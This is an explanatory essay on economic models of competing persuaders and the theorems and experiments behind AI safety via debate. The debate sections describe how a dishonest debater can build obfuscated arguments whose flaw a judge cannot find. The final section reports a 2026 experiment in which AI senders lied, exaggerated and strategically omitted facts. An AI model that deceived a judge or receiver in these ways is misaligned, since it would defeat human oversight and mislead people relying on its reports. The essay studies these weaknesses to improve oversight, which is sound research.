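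No other investigation gets more convictions. The judge convicts defendants with a given result only if at least half of them are guilty, and only 300 defendants are guilty, so she can convict at most 600. In general, the highest possible conviction rate is the prior probability of guilt divided by the standard of proof. With a standard of 90 per cent, the prosecutor could get at most 333 convictions, 33 of them of innocent people. A stricter standard therefore leads him to choose a more accurate investigation.

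Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to plot the sender's payoff against the decision-maker's belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the judge's belief in guilt is below one half and 1 otherwise. The height of a straight line from 0 at a belief of zero to 1 at a belief of one half is the best expected payoff he can get from any starting belief in between. At a starting belief of 0.3, it is 0.6. His investigation should produce the beliefs at the two ends of the line, which are certainty of innocence and a belief of exactly one half. If the judge acquitted any guilty defendants, the prosecutor could move them into the convicted group and add an equal number of innocent ones.

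Like the arbitrator who sees the claimant's skewed test, the judge makes no more correct decisions than she would without any evidence.

### A defender who can order further tests

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, added a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal even if the defendant is guilty. Tests are free, and each lawyer can order any test, including one that re-examines only the people whom the other side's test implicated. If the defence lawyer were the only lawyer, he would order no tests, because the judge acquits by default.

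Suppose the prosecutor orders his skewed test and the judge is about to convict 600 people. The defender can order a second test that identifies ten of the guilty ones and reveals nothing else. The remaining 590 now include 290 guilty people, just over 49 per cent, so the judge acquits them all and convicts only the ten. The prosecutor could then order a third test that sorts the 590 into a group of 580, half of them guilty, and ten people who are certainly innocent. That would win him 580 more convictions, but the defender could counter with yet another test.

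The lawyers in the model choose their tests at the same time, so these moves are only a way to find the equilibrium, where neither lawyer wants to test further. If the judge's belief that members of a group are guilty is at least one half but short of certainty, she convicts the whole group, and the defender gains by ordering a test that clears the innocent. If her belief is above zero but below one half, she acquits the whole group, and the prosecutor gains by ordering a test that exposes the guilty. Certainty is the only case in which neither lawyer gains from another test, so in equilibrium the judge learns the truth about everyone and convicts 300.

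| Who chooses the tests | Convicted, out of 1,000 | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender alone | 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| Prosecutor alone | 600 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Both | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Neutral investigator who runs the complete test | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that, with any number of parties and any preferences, an outcome is an equilibrium if no party would gain from further testing at any belief the outcome can produce. This condition can be checked separately for each party, which makes the model much easier to solve than most models of competition.

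The judge may learn less when the lawyers share an interest. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's second version of the trial, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the only question is whether the CIA got his confession legally or through torture. Both lawyers want to keep the CIA's methods secret, because terrorist organisations could use them to train their members better. Suppose the lawyers give this concern a weight of 16, on a scale where a conviction is worth 1. Then the judge can be left believing that the probability of a legal confession is 25 per cent or less, or 75 per cent or more, because the harm from a test that removed the remaining doubt would outweigh either lawyer's gain.

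With the same prior of 30 per cent, the least informative equilibrium leaves the judge's belief at 75 per cent in 100 cases out of 1,000 and at 25 per cent in the other 900. Competition still helps her a little, since she gets 250 verdicts wrong instead of the 300 she would get wrong if the prosecutor alone chose the tests.

Complete revelation is also an equilibrium in this version, although both lawyers would rather reveal nothing. If each expects the other to reveal everything, neither can change the result. Gentzkow and Kamenica find this prediction unappealing and suggest that the least informative equilibrium may be more sensible to study.

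### When competition can never reveal less than collusion

The defender could undo the prosecutor's skewed test because he could add whatever information was missing. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica generalized this into a condition on the tests available to each party. Whatever the others reveal, each party must be able to add tests that produce any more informative outcome the parties could produce together. They call such a set of tests Blackwell-connected, after the statistician David Blackwell. In his sense, one body of evidence is more informative than another if no decision-maker would prefer the second, whatever she has to decide.

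If the condition holds, the parties can never reveal more by colluding than by competing, whatever their preferences. If collusion did reveal more, the parties as a group would have to prefer that outcome, so at least one of them would gain from the extra information. That party could and would have supplied it alone.

If the condition fails, some party cannot supply the missing information alone. That party may be the only one that wants it revealed, while the others are indifferent and do nothing. Collusion would then reveal more than competition. The condition is therefore both necessary and sufficient to rule this out for all possible preferences, although competition may still work well for particular parties without it.

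In one of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, competition reveals less than collusion would. Two food companies compete, and one of them uses genetically modified ingredients. Studies of the ingredients' safety raise that company's expected sales and lower its rival's by less. Suppose each company can fund at most five studies. If they colluded, they would fund ten, because their joint profits rise with every study. When they compete, the first company funds five and the rival funds none. Without the limit, the first company could settle the question by itself, so collusion could not reveal more.

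The two drug companies in the first section, which each stayed silent about its own drug, also fail the condition, because neither could test the other's drug. If each could test the other's, a company that revealed its rival's results while the rival stayed silent would sell to 40 per cent of patients instead of 25, so silence on both sides would no longer be an equilibrium.

The condition is demanding and can fail even if each party could produce all the evidence alone. For example, if any party that runs trials must run at least two, and one party has already run two, no other party can bring the total to exactly three. In an injury dispute, the manufacturer may hold the only samples from the batch, and the claimant may refuse a biopsy. Each side then controls tests that the other cannot order, so the guarantee no longer applies.

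Even when the condition holds, competition may reveal different information rather than more. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two facts, one of which matters 100 times as much to the decision-maker as the other. Two senders with identical aims gain only if she acts correctly on the important fact and stays unsure of the minor one. A single sender would reveal the important fact, giving her a payoff of about 1.01. With two senders, there is an equilibrium in which both reveal only the minor fact. Neither can then withdraw it or gain by revealing the important one, so her payoff is 0.51.

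### Tests with independent errors

The defender in the trial could order a test that depended on the prosecutor's result. Often, though, the two sides hire separate laboratories whose errors are independent of each other. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, studied this case for parties whose interests are exactly opposed.

Suppose the defender orders only the laboratory test from the first section, which comes out positive for 80 per cent of guilty defendants and 10 per cent of innocent ones. The prosecutor can respond with a test that implicates all 300 guilty people and about 67 of the 700 innocent. About 60 guilty people and 60 innocent ones then test negative on the defender's test but are implicated by the prosecutor's, and the judge still convicts them. She convicts about 367 people in all. The defender will not rely on the laboratory test alone,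 because he could have limited convictions to 300 by ordering a complete test himself.

The same reasoning applies to any test that leaves some doubt. If either advocate orders one, the other can choose a test whose results in their own favor are strong enough to outweigh it. Both therefore order complete tests, and the judge learns the truth. Ravindran and Cui found that this happens in nearly all cases where the advocates' interests are exactly opposed. If the decision-maker chooses among a limited number of actions, she always learns enough to choose the best one.

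The result still holds if each party starts with private information, as a defence lawyer might, provided that information is not close to conclusive. It can also hold when the parties have a limited choice of tests. For example, two lobbyists who can choose only how many people to include in a standard trial will still, in general, reveal everything, as long as they can make the trial as large as they like.

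It can fail when the advocates have only a few tests to choose from. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, the decision-maker starts at 50 per cent, and each of two rivals can order a strong test, a test that reveals almost nothing, or no test. The first rival's strong test moves her belief to 25 or 75 per cent, and the second's moves it to 26 or 74. The first rival wins a point from the second if her belief ends at exactly 25 or 75, and loses a point to the second if it ends at 26 or 74.

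If only one rival took part, he would order his strong test, and the decision-maker would guess correctly about three times in four. When both take part, each can use the almost worthless test against the other, because it can shift a belief from 75 per cent to 74 and turn a win into a loss. Both order it, neither risks ordering the strong test, and she guesses correctly only 51 per cent of the time. The payoffs are contrived, but the example shows that exactly opposed interests are not enough to make competition informative.

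Competition can also reduce the information revealed when the parties' interests are only partly opposed. Ravindran and Cui report cases in which adding a sender creates an equilibrium that is less informative than any without him, and others in which more disagreement between two senders has the same effect. They also cite models by Boleslavsky and Cotton (2018) and Au and Kawai (2020) in which each sender can investigate only his own product or project. Those models have a single equilibrium, which does not fully reveal the truth.

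### Free tests and published results

A neutral investigator would run the most informative test available. Two opposed lawyers with unlimited tests can match him but cannot do better, as the last two rows of the table on the trial show. When only a few tests are available, he would pick the strong one that both lawyers avoid. The judge's reason to prefer the lawyers has to come from outside this model. For instance, she may doubt that the investigator is neutral or expect him to be lazy.

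Tests usually cost money, and more informative ones tend to cost more. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) assumed that the cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, and found that the method of drawing lines above the sender's payoff still works for a single sender. By the usual measure of uncertainty, entropy, the prosecutor's skewed test removes 0.28 bits and the complete test removes 0.88, so the complete test would cost about three times as much.

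Costs also stop the lawyers from removing all doubt. Suppose each further test costs $5,000 and an acquittal is worth $50,000 to the defender. If the judge thinks a defendant is 96 per cent likely to be guilty, the best further test offers about an 8 per cent chance of acquittal, worth $4,000, so the defender does not order it. He stops testing once the judge puts the probability of guilt above 95 per cent. A prosecutor with the same stakes stops once it is below 5 per cent.

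The other strong assumption is that the prosecutor reports every result. Suppose he can secretly repeat his skewed test up to three times, with independent errors, and show only a positive result. About 81 per cent of innocent defendants will test positive at least once. A judge who trusted him would convict 869 people, 569 of them innocent. If the judge suspected the repeated testing, she would put the chance of guilt after a positive result at about 35 per cent and acquit everyone.

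Gentzkow and Kamenica relax this assumption for competing senders. Each sender sees its results privately and may withhold them, but the decision-maker sees which tests each sender ordered, and senders can prove any result they choose to show. The equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the decision-maker saw every result herself. A court would therefore need a reliable record of the tests the lawyers had ordered, but it would not need to trust them to disclose the results. If a lawyer could order tests without the court's knowledge, his silence would be harder to interpret, as with the claimant who might or might not have a report.

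The judge in these models can also read everything effortlessly. Neither side can hide the other's evidence among irrelevant tests, so the worst a party can do is give her no new information.

### One sender against two in the laboratory

In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested a simplified version of the prosecutor's problem on 197 University of Arizona students. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and a receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly. A sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red.

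The sender did not know the ball's colour. He chose one of three detectors, and the receiver saw both his choice and any signal it sent. The full detector was always right. The skewed one signalled red for every red ball and for 20 per cent of blue balls. The third sent no signal. The sender should win 44 per cent of rounds with the skewed detector, compared with 30 per cent with the full one.

In the other treatment, a second sender earned money when the receiver guessed blue. He saw the first sender's detector and signal, then chose from a similar set of detectors whose skewed version favoured blue. If both senders use their skewed detectors, the first should win only 24 per cent of rounds, because the receiver should guess blue when the signals conflict. The first sender should therefore choose the full detector and win 30 per cent.

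| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| First sender chose the full detector | 25% | 34% |
| First sender chose the skewed detector | 66% | 48% |
| First sender chose no signal | 9% | 17% |
| Correct guesses possible from the signals | 87.9% | 95.6% |
| Correct guesses made | 86% | 93% |

The receivers were clearly better informed with two senders, and they used most of the extra information. But competition did not lead to full revelation, and the first senders still chose the skewed detector more often than the full one. About 73 per cent of the gain in information came from the second sender's own signals, and 27 per cent from more informative choices by the first. When Wu and Ye excluded the subjects who had repeatedly chosen to send no signal, possibly because they misunderstood the game, each source accounted for about half of the gain.

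The first senders had some reason to keep using the skewed detector. After it signalled red, the second senders gave the best reply only 56 per cent of the time, and 14 per cent of the time they sent nothing. When the two skewed detectors disagreed, the receivers guessed blue only 77 per cent of the time. The first senders earned about as much from the skewed detector as from the full one. In the theory, full revelation depends on an opponent who exploits every ambiguity, and the second senders often failed to do so.

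However, Wu and Ye cite a 2019 experiment by Battaglini and colleagues in which several committees with different aims gave a legislature no significantly better information than one committee did. Battaglini and colleagues attributed this to the additional information tending to confuse the legislature.

In every round of Wu and Ye's experiment, both senders could use the full detector for free, so an adviser who always chose it would have let the receiver guess correctly every time. With two opposed senders, the information supplied fell about four percentage points short of that benchmark, and the receivers' guesses fell about seven points short. The experiment did not include a sender with nothing at stake, so it does not measure how often a real neutral adviser would have chosen the full detector.

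## What the theorems about AI debate prove

When two opposed lawyers could order any test for free, the judge learned the truth, because each lawyer could exploit any doubt the other left. AI researchers have proposed training AI systems on the same principle. In their models, the advocates are AI systems that can work out far more than the judge, who has limited time and expertise. The theorems are about how hard a question the judge can answer correctly with limited checking.

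Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers, but this stops working when the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed training systems through debate. Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards only winning, so one system's gain is the other's loss. Both systems may defend the same answer. After training, users can take a system's answer without holding a debate.

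The proposal depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments are needed to determine whether this holds in any particular setting, but they prove a version of it for an ideal judge and debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Narrowing a dispute to one record

Suppose the maker keeps 16 batch records, six of which show contamination, and the arbitrator has time to read only one. One AI system, the defender, says seven records show contamination, and another, the challenger, disputes this. The defender must say how many of its seven are in each half of the records. The challenger picks the half it disputes, the defender splits that half's count in the same way, and they continue until one record is left.

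| Records in dispute | Defender's count | True count | How the defender splits its count | Half the challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 3 and 4 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 13–14 |
| 13–14 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 13 |

The arbitrator reads record 13, finds no contamination and rules for the challenger. She has checked four additions and one record. If the defender's total is wrong, at least one of its two halves must also be wrong, so the challenger can always pick a wrong half to dispute. If the total is right, the defender can give correct figures at every step, and the last record will match them. The truthful side therefore wins from either position.

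The reduction in checking grows with the number of records, and 20 splits are enough for about a million. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below an enormous limit, where the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number at the end. If the arbitrator had no challenger and chose the halves by tossing a coin, she would reach record 13 only one time in 16. With a million records, she would reach a given record about one time in a million.

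### The classes NP and PSPACE

Computer scientists call a check quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which one party can prove a "yes" with a document that the judge can check quickly. Whether a school can timetable its classes without a clash is one such question, because the judge can quickly check a finished timetable for clashes.

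PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A computer can try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory each time. As far as anyone knows, the first player could not prove in a short document that they can force a win, because the proof would need an answer to every possible sequence of replies. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, but nobody has proved it.

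Irving and colleagues prove that, for any question in PSPACE, there is a quick judge with whom optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. Their proof is short because it relies on an earlier result that every such question can be written as a two-player game with a limited number of moves and an outcome that is easy to check. The debaters play that game, and the side with the right answer has a winning reply to every move. If only one side speaks, the judge can settle the questions in NP, by asking whether any statement would convince her. If the other side may reply, she can ask whether there is a statement to which no reply is good enough. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, she can settle every question in PSPACE.

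The judge also needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, she must read. Suppose one side writes out the result of every step in a computation of about a million steps, and the other names a step it disputes. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that step, and three more for its claimed result and the two values that went into it. For any question that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits she must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The debaters still have to produce everything she doesn't read, and in this model they have unlimited computing power.

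### What the proof leaves to hope

The theorem proves that the truthful side has a winning strategy, but not that training will find that strategy or that a person will judge as reliably as the ideal judge. Irving and colleagues call their use of complexity classes an analogy and discuss several ways it might mislead.

People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Because a debate follows a single line of argument, the honest side can lose if that line depends on a premise that the judge wrongly rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving better judges more weight, or finding out which questions people cannot judge.

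The judge must also accept that one refuted point decides the debate. The defender of the seven records loses the whole debate over record 13. If one side in a debate about a drug makes a moving point and a weak one, and the other side refutes only the weak one, the judge must rule against the first side, even if she still finds the moving point convincing. She may also have to rule on a step whose technical terms she doesn't understand, by checking that it follows from steps both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expected this last idea to make readers uneasy.

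Training could fail even with a perfect judge. Developers would train a system by having two copies of it play against each other, as programs have done to master chess and Go. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both copies learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. They knew of no theory that guarantees such training will settle on the best strategy. Real systems will also fall short of the best strategy, and the theorem applies only to systems that play it.

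### Debaters with limited computing power

The challenger in the records example had to know the true count for every half. An AI system could read a few hundred records to get those counts, but the 2018 theorem also allows debates over 2 to the power of 300 cases, which no computer could go through. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for debates that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of work. They call a debate doubly efficient if the honest side needs little more computing than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs far less computing than the honest side.

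The theorems treat human judgment as a black box. The debaters and the judge can ask what people would say about a question, but they cannot inspect how people reach their answers. This matters for the choice between one advocate and two. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that one untrusted party can convince a quick judge of any true PSPACE statement if she may question that party at length and choose some questions at random. For purely mathematical questions, a second advocate therefore doesn't let her settle anything more. Shamir's result doesn't hold in general when the problem involves a black box, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that making two parties compete overcomes this difficulty.

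In the simplest protocol, the defender writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and the challenger picks one step. The judge asks a person to judge only that step. If an AI system drafts a contract, people have to read the same number of sentences however long the contract is.

People often disagree, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because its methods were flawed. The system must estimate what share of people would agree about the flaw, for example three quarters. If the challenger disputes this estimate, the judge asks a sample of people and rules for the system if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The honest side is guaranteed to win only 60 per cent of such debates, so the judge would need to hold many of them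 and go with the majority.

This version requires that small changes in people's opinions not greatly change the final conclusion. Even if a one-point shift in opinion never moves the conclusion by more than one point, the published protocol needs about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, because it tests whether the defender's figure is within a sixth of a percentage point. The number counts as constant because it does not grow with the length of the argument. A proof designed to keep the number small could probably reduce it a good deal. The theorem itself is well supported, since the researchers also wrote a version of the proof that a computer could check.

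The theorem still has two limits. It allows people's answers to vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. It also requires the defender to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short. For instance, a system that wrote a large program would have to document why every part of it works.

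### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debate that explores only part of a long argument avoids this problem but creates another. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates they held with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

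Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test quickly shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest defender says that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but to know which, the challenger would already have to be far along in factoring the number. It would have to guess again at every further split of the range, whereas in the records example the challenger could always see which half was wrong.

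The arbitrator cannot rule against every argument that the challenger says contains a hidden flaw, because a dishonest challenger could say this about a sound argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and one false step would ruin it. If exactly one step is false, a step she checks at random will still be correct 99.9 per cent of the time, and she would have to check 950 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw.

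Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust the argument about RSA-2048, since it plainly depends on a hard problem. They worried more about their physics questions, because they found that they could build a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one for every question they were studying. The debater supports a false answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false claims for the answer to look well supported.

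They concluded that, if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions depend on arguments that meet neither condition. For example, a toxicologist may rightly be 90 per cent sure of something but be unable to set out an argument that a lay arbitrator could check step by step.

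### An estimator in place of a challenger

Later protocols build on the idea of robust arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published one of them, prover-estimator debate, in June 2025, but its main theorem contained an error. Three other researchers found the error and helped them correct it in the July 2026 version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026).

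One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim.

Suppose the question is whether most of nine studies show that the product causes the claimant's injury, and there is only one round before a person reads a study. The prover can earn points in three ways, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

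- The opening is worth up to 1,000 points, depending on how much probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer.
- The consistency check is worth up to 3,000. It compares the estimator's figure for the main claim with the figure that its estimates for the nine studies imply.
- The final check is worth up to 9,000. It compares the estimator's figure for one study with a person's verdict on that study.

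In the last two checks, the prover can predict the direction of the estimator's error or make no prediction. It gains points only if its prediction is correct and loses points if it is wrong.

Suppose six of the nine studies do show a link, and the prover truthfully answers yes. An honest estimator gives the main claim a probability of 100 per cent, and the prover earns 1,000 points. If the estimator says 20 per cent, the prover expects only 200 points from the opening. But if the estimator then rates the studies accurately, its ratings imply 100 per cent, and the prover earns 80 per cent of 3,000 points, or 2,400. For the ratings to imply 20 per cent, the estimator must give an 80 per cent chance that at least two of the six studies are wrong, so it must underrate at least one of them by about 27 percentage points. The prover picks that study and earns at least 27 per cent of 9,000 points,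 again about 2,400. Either way, the estimator loses about 2,600 points by doubting the true claim, instead of 1,000.

Suppose only four studies show a link. Both systems know from other evidence that the claim is false, but neither knows which four studies show the link. If the prover answers yes anyway, the estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero and each study a probability of four ninths. These figures are consistent, and the prover can't predict whether any of them is too high or too low. The prover earns nothing on average, while a truthful "no" would have earned it 1,000. The hidden flaw no longer helps a dishonest prover, because the estimator doesn't have to find it.

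The example works because the conclusion does not depend on any one study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. With six supporting studies out of nine, ρ is 3. If a claim instead depended on 20 steps all being right, ρ would be 20. The estimator could then give the claim 20 per cent while underrating each step by only 4 percentage points. A truthful prover would earn 560 points, less than the 1,000 it would get from an honest estimator, so the estimator would profit from doubting a sound argument. A true but unstable argument can therefore fail. The protection against false arguments does not require stability.

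### What the equilibrium guarantee says

The guarantee concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy, anticipating the other's best response. Here the prover commits and the estimator responds. In every such equilibrium, the prover answers almost all questions correctly if it can solve the subclaims it relies on and its arguments are stable.

These conditions become very demanding in deep debates. In the one-round example, the theorem guarantees that the prover is right on at least 95 per cent of questions only if each condition fails on at most about one question in 900. With ρ equal to 4 and ten rounds, each may fail on at most about one question in 420 million. The two systems must also come equally close to their best strategies.

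The proof also requires an estimator whose errors the prover cannot predict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that one exists by starting with crude estimates and correcting them each time the prover finds a pattern in the errors. This process ends after a limited number of corrections, so the estimator does not need vastly more computing power than the prover. But nobody could carry out the process, because each correction uses the true answers. A good estimator would have to come from training instead. The theorem's limit on the estimator's size rises steeply with the number of subclaims at each level. The part that depends on this number is 128 for two subclaims and about 1.2 billion for nine.

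The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a particular debate can still reward the wrong answer. But developers could use the prover's average score to monitor training. In the example, a prover that was right on only 70 per cent of questions could not average much more than 700 points against a good estimator, while one that was always right would average at least 1,000.

### Honesty as the best strategy on each question

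*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems without relying on averages. The defender breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The challenger then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, and the process repeats on that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

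The measure is called fractional block sensitivity. The challenger gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. Suppose the defender says that six of nine studies support its claim. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a weight of one half on each of the six is enough, and the sensitivity is 3. The challenger picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If the main claim is false, at least two of the six are false, so the challenger picks a false one at least a third of the time.

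| Supporting studies claimed, out of nine | Errors needed to overturn the claim | Sensitivity | Minimum chance of picking a false study if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 20% |

Suppose every claim rests on nine subclaims, there are four levels, and the sensitivity is 3 throughout. A full check would cover 6,561 items at the bottom. The chances multiply from level to level, so one run of the debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/3⁴, or 1 in 81, and 242 runs would catch it with a probability of 95 per cent. An honest defender never loses a run, so a single loss proves there is a mistake. If the sensitivity were 5, reaching the same probability would take 1,871 runs. If all nine subclaims had to be true at every level, the sensitivity would be 9, and checking all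 6,561 items would be quicker than debating.

Following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both sides, so each does best by being honest whatever the other does. This holds for each question separately and does not depend on which side commits first. Li and colleagues expect such an outcome to be easier to reach in training than a Stackelberg equilibrium. The honest defender must still be able to solve every subclaim it uses, and it must find a way to break down its claim that keeps the sensitivity low.

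Unlike an advocate, the challenger in this protocol doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, because it computes weights by a known method and then picks at random. A neutral program or an arbitrator with a computer could do this equally well. The opponent in the records example was far more valuable because it could see where the error was.

### A limit on what any protocol can do

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels and every item at the bottom is a separate question for human judgment. To be right with 95 per cent probability, the judge and an honest challenger must together consult human judgment at least 0.9ρ^d times, including the challenger's own predictions of what people would say. In the example with a sensitivity of 3 and four levels, that is 73 times,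 compared with 242 in their protocol. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the questions put to real people to one, but its debaters would then have to work through all 6,561 items.

The proof relies on the checkers looking at some items less often than others, whatever plan they follow. If the sensitivity is high, a liar can find a set of items that would change the answer and that the checkers will probably miss. Suppose six of nine studies support a conclusion and the checkers have time to read one. There is always a pair of supporting studies that they look at no more than a third of the time, and if both are false, most of the nine studies no longer support the conclusion.

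The limit might not apply if debaters knew more about how people judge than the answers people give. Shamir's proof, for example, depends on knowing exactly how the judge checks a claim. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like a computer program, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

Robust arguments may not need a second system. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extended the theory of interactive proofs, in which a judge questions a single untrusted party, to problems that involve human judgment. According to Li and colleagues, one of its results covers computations whose outcome stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The parties have to fix the whole computation in advance, whereas the defender in Li and colleagues' debate can decide how to break down its claim as the debate goes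 on.

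## Whether the economic conditions hold for competing AI advisers

In both the debate theorems and the economists' models, two opposed advisers address a decision-maker who knows less than they do. The economic results depend on what the advisers know and can prove, what they want, how the decision-maker interprets what they say, and how much effort searching takes. The table shows what corresponds to each of these conditions in AI debate.

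| Economic condition | What fills the role in AI debate | How the debate theorems treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties hold the same evidence | Two copies of one model | Later theorems replace it with a limit on computing: the honest side must be able to afford its work |
| Parties can withhold evidence but not fake it | A step, record or quotation that the judge checks | They assume it for the final check only |
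| The parties want opposite decisions | A reward that one system gains and the other loses | They assume it |
| The decision-maker is skeptical | A judge who follows the protocol | They replace skepticism with a fixed rule |
| Searching takes effort that someone must reward | Computing, which training may or may not encourage | Later theorems limit the amount, but none gives a debater a reason to avoid the work |

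### Two copies of one model

Milgrom and Roberts's opponents could correct each other because both had the same report. Two copies of one AI model nearly meet this condition, since both learned the same things in training. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem, the debaters also have unlimited computing power, so either can work out any answer.

Two copies with equal knowledge can also miss the same things. If neither can find the flaw in an argument about RSA-2048, the challenger is no better off than Mr. Right was in Block and Parker's experiment when he had no clue what to look for. Equal knowledge also removes the advantage that Shin found in hearing the parties, which came from the silence of the better-informed side.

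The debaters must also know more than the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the earlier experiments on this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on a reading test when the judges lacked full access to the passage. Michael and colleagues (2023) also let debaters read a passage the judge could not see, and found that debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. In the same setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI systems helped weaker judges.

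In tests without the hidden passage, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the gains they found for debate over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic as smaller than those in the hidden-passage experiments.

A debater who has a passage that the judge can't see can settle many disputes by quoting it. But developers want to use debate where the AI systems are more skilled than the judge, and a judge can't check skill by reading a quotation. In a 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

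### Evidence the judge can check

In the theorems, most of what the debaters say is cheap talk, and the judge sees hard evidence only at the end, in one record or one study. The judge can give weight to the earlier statements because the opponent could have steered the debate towards any of them. The debaters resemble Lipman and Seppi's parties, who could prove only part of what they knew.

AI advisers outside a formal protocol mix checkable and uncheckable claims. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) models this as a game in which AI systems play both sender and receiver. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and half of them are checkable. The receiver reads the sender's message, makes a few checks that each reduce its payoff, and estimates all the facts. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's payoff, and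 a lie exposed by a check reduces it by much more.

Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair of systems, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When claims were free and unchecked, the sender lied and exaggerated much more, and the receiver's estimates were worst. When the receiver could see the truth of every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead, and the receiver's estimates were best. The models of cheap talk and verifiable disclosure predict the same ordering.

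The receivers did not interpret omissions as those economic models predict. In the 24-fact version, the five senders left out between 50 and 77 per cent of the facts, weighted by importance. Three of the five receivers (Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) estimated the omitted facts at almost exactly their average value. Full skepticism would have been a mistake, because making claims reduces the sender's payoff and an omitted fact therefore need not be a bad one. But the sellers in the five-grade example could hide poor machines because buyers treated omissions as uninformative.

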